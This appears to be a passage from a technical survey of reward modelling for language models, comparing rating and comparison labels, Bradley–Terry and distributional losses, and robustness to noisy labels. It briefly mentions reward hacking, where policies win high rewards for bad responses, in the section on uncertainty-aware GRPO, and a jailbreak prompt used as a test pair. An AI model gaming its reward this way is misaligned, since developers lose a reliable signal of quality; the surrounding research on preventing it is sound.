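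Wang and colleagues tested converting ratings into comparisons by treating the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the preferred one. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model, with DPO on the converted ratings and, separately, on direct comparisons. Training on converted ratings lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with a language model as judge, from 38.1 to 32.6, while training on direct comparisons raised it to 40.4. The two scores after training had standard errors of about 1.5.

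### Regression and Bradley–Terry on the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference has both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two approaches fairly. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, where the overall score is the average of four category scores.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
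|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain, started from helpfulness regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
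| Margin, started from helpfulness regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, started from helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The margin and scaled losses use the graded preferences. Exaggerating the parameter changes between the helpfulness regression model and the final scaled model raised the RewardBench score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024. The scores are now useful only for comparing the losses.

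Differences of a point or less are weak evidence. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the standard error is about half a point for each overall score and up to 0.7 points for the difference between two models. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose among up to four saved versions of each model, which inflates the results. For the five-attribute model, they also used RewardBench to search for the best attribute weights, trying 21 values for each, or about four million combinations. The five-attribute model still scored below the model trained on helpfulness alone.

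Another result gives a sense of how noisy the scores are. The team removed 42 of the roughly 10,000 training prompts because they might overlap with RewardBench, then retrained the best model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They consider this drop negligible, but it is larger than the 0.3-point gap between helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley–Terry.

The 1.5-point gap between regression and plain Bradley–Terry is more likely to be real, but the loss may not explain it, because the two methods used different amounts of training data from the same pool of prompts and responses. Bradley–Terry training made one pass over the 6,766 pairs left after the clean-up, while regression made two passes over about 20,000 rated responses.

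Starting from the regression model raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points for all three Bradley–Terry losses. The gain must come from limited data or training, because the starting point wouldn't matter with unlimited data and complete training. Only the scaled version scored higher than the regression model it started from, by 0.7 points. Training with regression from the scaled Bradley–Terry model gave 92.2, lower than regression alone. The team attributes this to the Bradley–Terry rewards, which could be as low as −35, far outside the range of 0 to 4 that regression has to predict.

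Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels. That conclusion is reasonable for accuracy on RewardBench, which tests only the order of two responses, but the rewards differ much more between formats. A regression score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can use a fixed cut-off to filter training data. The best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a fixed cut-off wouldn't work.

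### Training on both kinds of label at once

Instead of using the two losses one after the other, a developer can add them together. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, gives one network two sets of outputs. One output is a single reward, trained on comparisons, and the others predict the attribute ratings:

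loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + squared error of the attribute ratings.

Both parts of the loss use the same features, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different responses. The formula has no term for weighting one part against the other, so the units of the ratings affect how much each part contributes. For example, rescaling ratings from 0–4 to 0–1 makes their squared errors 16 times smaller.

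The table gives average RewardBench scores. In the first and third rows, the training data were 400,000 comparisons and a large set of ratings by GPT-4. In the other rows, they were 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings.

| Base model and comparisons | Regression alone | Attribute outputs after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
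| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The single reward also improved. With Gemma 2B, its score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger datasets and from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller ones. But the joint model always had more data than the model it was compared with, because it was trained on both the comparisons and the ratings. The table shows that adding comparisons helps a model trained on ratings, but it doesn't show that adding the losses together is the best way to use the comparisons.

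A better test compared the joint model with the averaged scores of two separate models, one for each kind of label. Zhang and colleagues used the rewards to select responses and to train a policy, on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. A larger reward model scored the results. The joint model did better than the separate pair in both tasks. In selecting responses, the pair did worse than even Bradley–Terry alone, because the regression model was weak.

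Their theory supports joint training only under favourable conditions. One theorem states that the average attribute score is at least c·(single reward) − ε, for some constants c and ε. They also assume that the features are bounded, which makes both scores bounded, so the inequality always holds for a large enough ε. It is informative only if ε is small, which they don't show. Another theorem states that joint training reduces the error of both sets of outputs. It assumes that the model is correctly specified, in which case extra labels simply reduce noise. If the model is misspecified and the network can't fit both kinds of label, adding one loss also changes what the outputs trained with the other loss converge to.

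### What comparisons leave out about trade-offs between prompts

Regression may also have the advantage of teaching a reward model how much better one response is than another, which RewardBench can't measure. Suppose a policy can either correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt or improve the wording on two others. If we count wins, improving the wording is better, but a developer who values the medical correction at 100 and each change of wording at 0.2 would prefer the correction.

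Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always choose the right policy from labels that only record which response is better. They take two policies that differ on two prompts, where each policy is better on one prompt. Two developers agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. The developers' labels are identical, so any algorithm gives them the same policy, which is wrong for one of them. Earlier impossibility results came from disagreement between labellers, but this one holds even for a single person with consistent views.

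Bradley–Terry infers the reward gap between two responses from the share of people who choose each one, so the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would reject a response with a spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice when offered a version without the flaw, so both pairs get similarly large reward gaps.

The problem arises only if the policy has to make trade-offs between prompts. A policy that could give the best response to every prompt would need only the ranking of the responses to each one. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training and found that the loss rose overall for 27% of them, which suggests that real training does worsen responses to some prompts while improving others.

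Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the damage can be. They describe a language model as a set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and assume that the model can't pick the ideal strategy for every question. The following values fit their example.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
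|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If the model must use one strategy for all three questions, Z is the best choice. But X beats Z on two of the questions and has the highest Borda score, so training on comparisons selects X. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with m strategies and any algorithm that learns from noiseless comparisons, there are values for which the best available policy is better than the algorithm's policy by a factor on the order of √m. This is a worst-case result, like the distortion results for people who disagree.

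Noise in the labels can reveal the gaps if we know how it depends on the values, as in the usual Bradley–Terry formula. But Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case factor is on the order of m when the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of the two values, which is also a Bradley–Terry model.

One paper suggests that training on comparisons between responses may discourage language models from checking their own work. Its test used 50 reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which reconsidered earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, usually preferred the more direct answer. Because the test used no human labellers and only correct answers, it doesn't show how people weigh the extra length against a lower risk of error.

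### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If w is the stated payment for replacing y with y′, the loss is

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

The best-fitting gap is the average payment. This loss is also used to train a policy directly, which amounts to IPO with a target that depends on the payment instead of being the same for every pair. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that naming a payment took 6–10% longer than only choosing.

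In the most direct test, labellers compared two policies that differed on three prompts. For each prompt, they chose a response and named a payment, then they said which policy they preferred overall. Training on payments picked the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases.

When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the payments, the gains were smaller. It ranked held-out pairs correctly 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. With each pair weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The theory predicts this pattern, but most of the figures are close to chance. In a simulation with exact reward gaps as labels, the advantage was much larger, with an average reward 50% higher than DPO's.

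Two of the team's arguments against Bradley–Terry are weaker. The first is that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but Bradley–Terry makes that assumption about the noise in a choice, not about how gaps vary across pairs. The second is that rewards trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than DPO's rewards did. But DPO's rewards aren't in units of payment, so some of their error may only reflect the difference in scale.

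This evidence doesn't apply to ordinary ratings. Whitfill and Slocum themselves reject five-point scales because the steps have no fixed value. A perfect answer about film trivia and a perfect answer about a drug overdose both get a 4 for helpfulness, so the ratings don't show which prompt matters more. Rater offsets do little harm here, since a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out, but stretching the rewards for some prompts more than others can change which policy is best.

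Payments also depend on the labeller. A rich labeller may offer more for the same improvement, so the team divided each person's payments by their standard deviation. Like the rescaling of groups' rewards discussed earlier, this removes real differences in how much people care.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer may not need many numerical judgments. They cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor by adding a number of these judgments that grows only with the square of log m. They say how to collect and calibrate them is still an open question. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers the strength of a preference from how long the labeller took to choose. In tests, it recovered differences in utility better than Bradley–Terry, but its advantage shrank as response times became a noisier signal of strength.

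## Fitting a range of rewards to each response

Suppose everyone rates one response 3 out of 5, while half the raters give another response a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Regression assigns both a reward of 3. A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each response, so the developer can see that raters disagree about the second one.

A reward model's score for a response can be uncertain because people want different things, because one person answers differently on different days, or because the model was trained on too few similar responses. If people want different things, the developer has to decide how to weigh their views. If individuals answer inconsistently, averaging more labels removes most of the noise. If the model lacks data, labels on similar responses will help. Only this last kind of uncertainty disappears with unlimited data. Siththaranjan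 and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to capture the spread that remains.

### Two losses for comparisons

Their first version computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats its reward as normally distributed. To explain a comparison, the model imagines drawing one reward for each response and choosing the higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with variance σ(A)² + σ(B)², so the loss for a label that favours A is

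−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

If A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2. When every response has the same standard deviation, this model is Thurstone's.

The second version uses a categorical distribution, which assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reward drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting half. Unlike a normal distribution, a categorical distribution can represent an even split in opinion about a response, with half the probability near 0 and half near 1.

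Neither loss fixes the scale of the rewards. Bradley–Terry sets the unit of reward by fixing the width of the noise, but the first version learns that width. The categorical loss uses only the order of the ten values, so raising the top value from 1 to 100 would change the means and spreads but not the loss.

To measure how much the labels depend on things the model can't see, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variance explained:

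r² = variance of the means across responses / (variance of the means across responses + average variance within a response).

If these variances are 4 and 1, r² is 0.8. In an artificial test, each response had a position between 0 and 1. At positions below 0.8, a response's value equalled its position. Above that, a hidden coin flip set the value to either twice its position or zero. The trained models correctly gave wide distributions to responses at positions above 0.8.

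### The test on mixed labels

The team then trained both versions on the HH-RLHF labels described earlier, in which the criterion was sometimes helpfulness and sometimes harmlessness.

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as it should. The absolute values are harder to interpret. The categorical loss included a small bonus for spreading probability over many values, which widens the distributions and lowers r². If the calculation covers many prompts, the variance of the means also includes arbitrary differences between the prompts' zero points.

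As a cautious reward, the team used the 0.01-quantile, the value that a draw falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. In one example, the prompt was a jailbreak attempt to get a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger σ, so the harmful answer's 0.01-quantile was lower than the refusal's.

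| Reward, trained on both kinds of label | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from using the low quantile, since both distributional models did worse than Bradley–Terry when the team used their means. The cautious categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 test pairs (13%), compared with 47 (25%) for Bradley–Terry. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so this reduction is convincing, but the smaller one for the mean-and-variance model is not. The categorical model was 2 percentage points less accurate than Bradley–Terry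 on helpfulness.

A low quantile penalizes any response that divides people, whichever side has more at stake. In the earlier example, 80% of people favour A by 1 unit and 20% favour B by 10. If A is worth 0 to everyone, B has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so the cautious reward from a normal fit is −9.0 for B, although nobody values it below −1. The Pell Grant advice has the same pattern, so a cautious reward would make the chatbot even less likely to mention it.

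### Comparisons don't determine the spread

Both losses treat the two rewards as independent draws, as if different people had judged the two responses. But one labeller judges both, so her tastes affect both rewards. Suppose half the labellers value A at 3 and B at 2, and the other half value A at −2 and B at −3. Everyone prefers A, but with independent draws from these distributions, A would win only 75% of the time. The true distributions therefore fit the labels badly, and training will move the model away from them.

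That error is partly harmless, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change their choices. It matters more when people have opposed tastes. If half the people value A at 1 and B at −1, and the other half do the reverse, the reward gap is 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. Adding the variances of the two responses gives only 2, so even a model with the correct distribution for each response would understate how much people disagree.

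The table below shows another, more basic limit. Each population consists of two equal halves, and everyone's choices follow Bradley–Terry. The last two rows come from a construction by Shirali and colleagues.

| Gap between A and B in each half | Share choosing A | Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and −3 | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 1.19 and 0.27 | 66.7% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
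| 3.37 and −0.55 | 66.7% | 1.41 | 1.96 |

The first two populations produce identical comparison data, and so do the last two. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can recover the variance of reward gaps from anonymous comparisons. An M-estimator minimises a sum of one term per label, as nearly all the losses in this report do. With unlimited data, the average loss for a pair is p times the term for a win by A plus (1 − p) times the term for a win by B, where p is the share choosing A. The population affects the loss only through p, so populations with the same shares give the same estimate.

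Distributional preference learning still produces a σ because it assumes that the distributions have a particular shape and are independent. Under those assumptions, a response has a large σ if its chance of winning changes slowly with the quality of its opponent. For example, it might beat poor responses only 60% of the time and lose to excellent ones only 60% of the time. This could happen because people disagree about the response or because everyone finds it hard to judge and chooses inconsistently, so we can't use σ to tell which is the cause.

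Estimating σ also takes many comparisons. For n responses to a prompt, the mean-and-variance model has 2n − 2 unknowns once the zero point and scale are fixed, and the responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three responses give three shares for four unknowns, so the developer needs at least four responses and labels on every pair. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so the network has to estimate σ from similar responses to other prompts.

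Asking each person the same question twice provides the missing information. Let J be the probability that a random person chooses A both times, and m the mean gap. If a person's two answers are independent given her rewards, J − p² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Shirali and colleagues divide this by the squared slope of the logistic curve at m to estimate the variance of the gaps. For the first population in the table, the estimate is 0.85, close to the true value of 1. For the second, it is 3.3, while the true value is 9. The formula gives the more divided population a higher estimate but understates how divided it is. For an even vote, the estimate cannot exceed 4.

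### Learning the spread from ratings

Ratings show the spread more directly. If several people rate the same response, the developer can see how much their ratings differ, but not whether each person would give the same rating again. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) fitted ratings with the quantile loss described earlier. The model predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness or code style.

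Linear layers on top of a frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters predict the quantiles for each attribute. A second network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the final quantiles are weighted averages of the attribute quantiles. Dorka trained the second network on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the reward.

The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single number for each attribute. The difference is within sampling error. Dorka suspects that his model handles conflicting labels better, but he lists training on raw, conflicting labels as future work. Much of the spread the model learned may instead come from information missing from its frozen features. If those features are the same for a correct program and one with a bug, the model will predict a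 wide range for both, even if every rater knows which one works.

Averaging the quantiles can also hide a conflict between attributes. Suppose a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with no uncertainty in either score, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every averaged quantile is 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread. A mixture of the two distributions would put half its probability at 0 and half at 1.

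To train a cautious policy, Dorka replaced the mean reward with the average of −e^(−λr), where λ controls how strongly low rewards count. With λ = 2, a response that always earns 0.5 scores −0.37, while one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores −0.57. Compared with a policy trained on the mean, the cautious policy had higher predicted rewards between the 5th and 25th percentiles and a similar average. But these figures come from the same reward model used to train both policies, so they don't show that people would find fewer of the responses bad.

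### Nine ratings learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, uses a categorical distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 but learns it mainly from comparisons. A prompt asks a language model to rate a response, and the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits become the distribution. The average rating serves as the reward. The loss is

−log P(rating of the chosen response > rating of the rejected response),

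where the two ratings are again independent draws. Moving probability for the chosen response from rating k to k + 1 raises its chance of winning in proportion to the probability that the rejected response has rating k. Unanimous labels therefore push the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. The ends of the scale keep the rewards finite, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not.

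Because the loss doesn't count ties toward either preference, it can lead the model to spread out its ratings even when nobody disagrees. Suppose people find A and B equally good and split evenly when they have to choose. If the model rates both 5 with certainty, it assigns zero probability to either preference, and the loss is infinite. If it can't distinguish the two responses, the loss for that pair is lowest when all nine ratings are equally likely. The categorical loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues avoids this by counting a tie as half a win for each response.

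The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 comparisons. Replacing the new loss with Bradley–Terry in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on every benchmark. The new loss had a much smaller advantage over Bradley–Terry with a margin, scoring 64.3 and 68.1 in two tests on role-play data, compared with 64.2 and 67.9.

In a further version, annotators also label responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves the model's ratings of those responses into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. This raised the role-play scores to 65.4 and 70.2. It also improved calibration, the match between the model's confidence in a quality level and how often that level is correct. The average mismatch was 26.7 percentage points for the original language model, 10.6 after training on comparisons and 5.2 with the added quality labels. A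 model can be well calibrated in this sense even if the spread of its ratings doesn't match how much people disagree.

### Telling contested pairs from agreed ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested that match using individual human labels. They studied 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including those the original team had dropped because annotators disagreed, and 10,000 from MultiPref, where four people compared each pair. They called a pair contested if people preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs met this definition.

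Three of the researchers read samples of contested pairs and recorded likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, and unclear prompts in 22% and 20%. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 24% and 14%. This suggests most disagreement reflects differences in taste. However, they inferred the causes from the texts, and without repeated labels from the same people they couldn't measure how consistent each annotator was.

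They then looked at how ordinary reward models score such pairs. For a regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average reward gap was 1.57 on pairs where people agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most people saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on contested pairs with strong preferences in both directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model treats contested pairs like agreed ones, but the figures support a weaker claim, since the gap for contested pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed pairs and ties. Even so, the model strongly favours one side in many cases where people are divided.

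Their own distributional model changes the mean-and-variance method in three ways. It trains on the full set of answers for each pair. It also uses ties and grades, treating a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and above 1.5 as a strong one. These fixed thresholds work like those of the ordered logit, but with a normal curve, and they also set the scale of the rewards. Finally, it allows the two rewards in a pair to be correlated:

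variance of the difference = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ·σ(A)·σ(B).

The correlation ρ is the share of people who rated the two responses as tied, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. Since ρ can't be negative, it can represent people who judge the responses alike, but not two groups with opposite tastes, which would require a negative correlation.

Another model uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to predict the probability of each of the five possible ratings for a response. A response counts as divisive if the model assigns high probability to both 1 and 5.

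The table shows each model's accuracy and its AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher disagreement score to a random strongly contested pair than to a random pair that isn't strongly contested. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For ordinary models, a smaller reward gap between the two responses counts as a higher disagreement score.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
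|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, independent | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The gap from an ordinary model is useless for this purpose, probably because it is also small when people agree that two responses are equally good. The distributional models do only modestly better than chance. Even the best one ranks a contested pair below an uncontested one about a third of the time. Each test used 500 pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 were strongly contested, so the AUROC figures have a standard error of about 0.04. This makes it hard to distinguish the revised mean-and-variance model from the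 independent version on HelpSteer2.

The comparison doesn't show how much harm the independence assumption does, because the revised model also differs in other ways. Poor training may also contribute to the independent version's low accuracy, since Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a model trained with the same loss was as accurate on HH-RLHF as one trained with Bradley–Terry.

Zhang and colleagues also used the rating-distribution model to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot responses. Some chatbots complied with 21 of the 50 prompts the rating-distribution model ranked as most divisive, while others refused them, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. So even a weak detector can help people decide which examples to review.

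### Using uncertainty while training a policy

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted spread during reinforcement learning. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the average of the rewards from its reward and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

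One unreliable reward can distort the advantages of a whole group of responses. In one example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful answer gets a reward of 8, while a long one full of buzzwords gets 20. The average reward of the four responses is 9, so training discourages the useful answer, which has an advantage of −0.15, and encourages the long one, which has an advantage of 1.66.

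Pan and colleagues train a reward model with the quantile loss and use its median as the reward. The predicted quantiles divide the possible rewards into bins of equal probability. They then use held-out data to find how many neighbouring bins an interval needs to contain the actual reward in, say, 90% of cases. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of that many bins, and a wide interval indicates an uncertain reward. The algorithm treats this width as noise and gives uncertain responses less weight when it computes advantages. On three datasets, Pan and colleagues report better calibration, less reward hacking (high rewards for bad responses) and better final responses than with standard GRPO.

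The intervals provably reach the intended coverage on average if new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source. Policy training breaks this condition because the policy gradually writes responses unlike those in the held-out data. A stronger guarantee, for each response separately, requires the distribution of rewards to have a single peak, so it doesn't apply when raters split into two opposed camps.

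Pan and colleagues want to detect unfamiliar responses, for which the reward model lacks data. But the quantile loss trains the model to estimate a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much rewards vary among responses like those in the training set. Nothing in the loss makes the interval widen for unfamiliar text. Developers can look for missing data by training several reward models and checking where they disagree, but Pan and colleagues consider this too expensive for large language models.

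If the intervals do capture disagreement among people, using a low quantile teaches the policy to avoid responses that divide people. Reducing the weight of these uncertain responses instead means that the policy learns little from them in either direction.

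## Limiting the harm from extreme judgments and wrong labels

In reward modelling, "heavy tails" and "outliers" can refer to at least four different problems, and a loss that handles one well may handle another badly.

| What is extreme | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a person's judgment | A labeller occasionally picks a response she would normally find far worse | Bradley–Terry underestimates large reward gaps |
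| What a few people have at stake | One user in a thousand would suffer serious harm | Squared error on unbounded labels lets her outweigh everyone else; Bradley–Terry, which follows the Borda score, barely registers her |
| A label | A labeller clicks the wrong button or enters a stray 0 | Squared error shifts the average rating; log loss on comparisons shrinks the gaps |
| Error in the learned reward | The reward model gives a meaningless text a reward of 500 | Policy training makes such texts more common, whichever loss produced the reward |

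### Noise with heavy tails

Suppose the difference in noise between two responses follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. A then wins with probability 1/2 + arctan(gap)/π. True gaps of 1 and 10 give choice probabilities of 75% and 96.8%, which Bradley–Terry converts into gaps of 1.10 and 3.42. This preserves their order but shrinks the ratio between them from tenfold to about threefold, and no choice of β in the KL penalty can restore it.

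A developer who expects such noise can use the Cauchy curve as the link function, which would recover both gaps. It also limits the effect of any one wrong label. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the gap. When the model scores the rejected response 10 higher than the chosen one, that slope is 0.10, compared with 1.0 for a logistic link that is equally steep at a predicted probability of 50%.

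If people's choices follow the logistic curve, the Cauchy link distorts the reward gaps, turning gaps of 1 and 3 into 0.89 and 6.7. Its loss also isn't convex, so a model that starts out badly wrong learns little from the correct labels that contradict it.

### Labels that are simply wrong

A slip of the mouse is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. If a share ε of answers flips at random, the share choosing A becomes

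ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(gap).

If 10% of preference labels are randomly flipped, a response A whose true reward is 3 higher than the alternative's gets 86.2% of the recorded votes instead of 95.3%, and Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of 1.83. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78. Even if everyone prefers A, the fitted gap can't exceed log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

Flipped labels don't change which response in a compared pair gets the higher fitted reward, as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but they can change the order of responses that nobody compared. Suppose the true rewards are 5 for B, 4 for A, 2 for C and 0 for D, and labellers compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. If 10% of labels flip, A's fitted reward is 2.83 above D's (about 1.42 from each of the two comparisons that link them), while B's is only 2.14 above D's, so A wrongly ranks above B.

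Flips also make each label less informative. Near an even split, the information per label is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², so matching the precision of clean labels takes 1.6 times as many labels with 10% flips and 6 times as many with 30%. The theory in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* has the same factor. In its experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy held up at higher flip rates when the model's internal features separated the two kinds of example more widely.

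Labeling errors that depend on the content of the responses are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A if they checked both responses, because B cites a study that doesn't exist. If 60% of those people miss the fabrication and choose B for its confident tone, A gets only 32% of the votes. B's reward is then 0.75 higher than A's, and more labels of the same kind won't correct this error.

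Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in HH-RLHF and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the altered data. With random swaps, the average reward gap halved at a swap rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The flip formula predicts halving at 15% when the original gap is 3 and at 25% when it is close to zero, so the larger model's 33% probably also reflects limited training.

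Swapping 30% of the labels did much more harm when the swapped pairs were those with the smallest reward gaps, where a small change in reward is enough to reverse the preference. In the smaller model, these swaps changed the preferred response in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps.

Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Wu had 50 people compare responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. This suggests that many judgments are weakly held, but the 91% isn't a labelling error rate, because ordinary labelling sites don't swap people's answers. The participants also agreed with only 56.1% of the existing HH-RLHF labels, but the disagreements could reflect differences in taste as well as mistakes.

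### How far one label can move the fit

An influence function measures how much a small share of extra labels changes the result. Mix a share ε of copies of one label z into the data, and let θ(ε) be the new best-fitting parameters. The influence of z is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0. At the best fit, the average gradient is zero:

(1 − ε)·(average gradient on the original data) + ε·(gradient on z) = 0.

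Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives

influence of z = −V⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z),

where V is the average curvature from the sandwich variance. For half the squared error, V is 1, so a rating's influence is its distance from the mean and has no limit.

Suppose five people give response A ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, and five give response B ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Let e be the distance between a rating and the prediction.

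| Loss | Influence of a distant rating | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Grows with distance | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Absolute error | Constant | 4 | 3 |
| Huber loss: squared error up to e = 1, then a straight line | Constant | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| −exp(−e²/2) | Falls to zero | 4.00 | 3.37 |

Squared error ranks B first, and the other three losses rank A first. If the 0 was a mistake, A should win. But if A is a recipe and only the fifth rater noticed a poisonous ingredient, the mean gives the better ranking, and the last loss gives almost no weight to the only correct rating.

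A bounded rating scale limits the harm from an extreme rating even before the developer chooses a loss. On a scale from 0 to 4, one of five raters can move the average by at most 0.8. The payment labels described earlier have no such limit, so if one of five labellers types 400 instead of 4, the average payment rises by about 79.

When annotators must choose between two responses, log loss limits the size of each label's gradient with respect to the gap between the responses' scores to at most 1. IPO's squared loss sets no such limit. A limit per label doesn't cap one person's total influence, though, because that person can submit thousands of labels. The same is true of the bound on the effect of one comparison in generalized Bradley–Terry models.

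### Why maximum likelihood is fragile

*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025) gives a simple example of contamination. Nearly all the data follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a share ε lies near a distant value a. If the model is a normal curve with an adjustable mean, the mean that minimises the KL divergence is ε·a. If one value in a thousand is 10,000, the best-fitting mean is 10, where almost none of the data lie.

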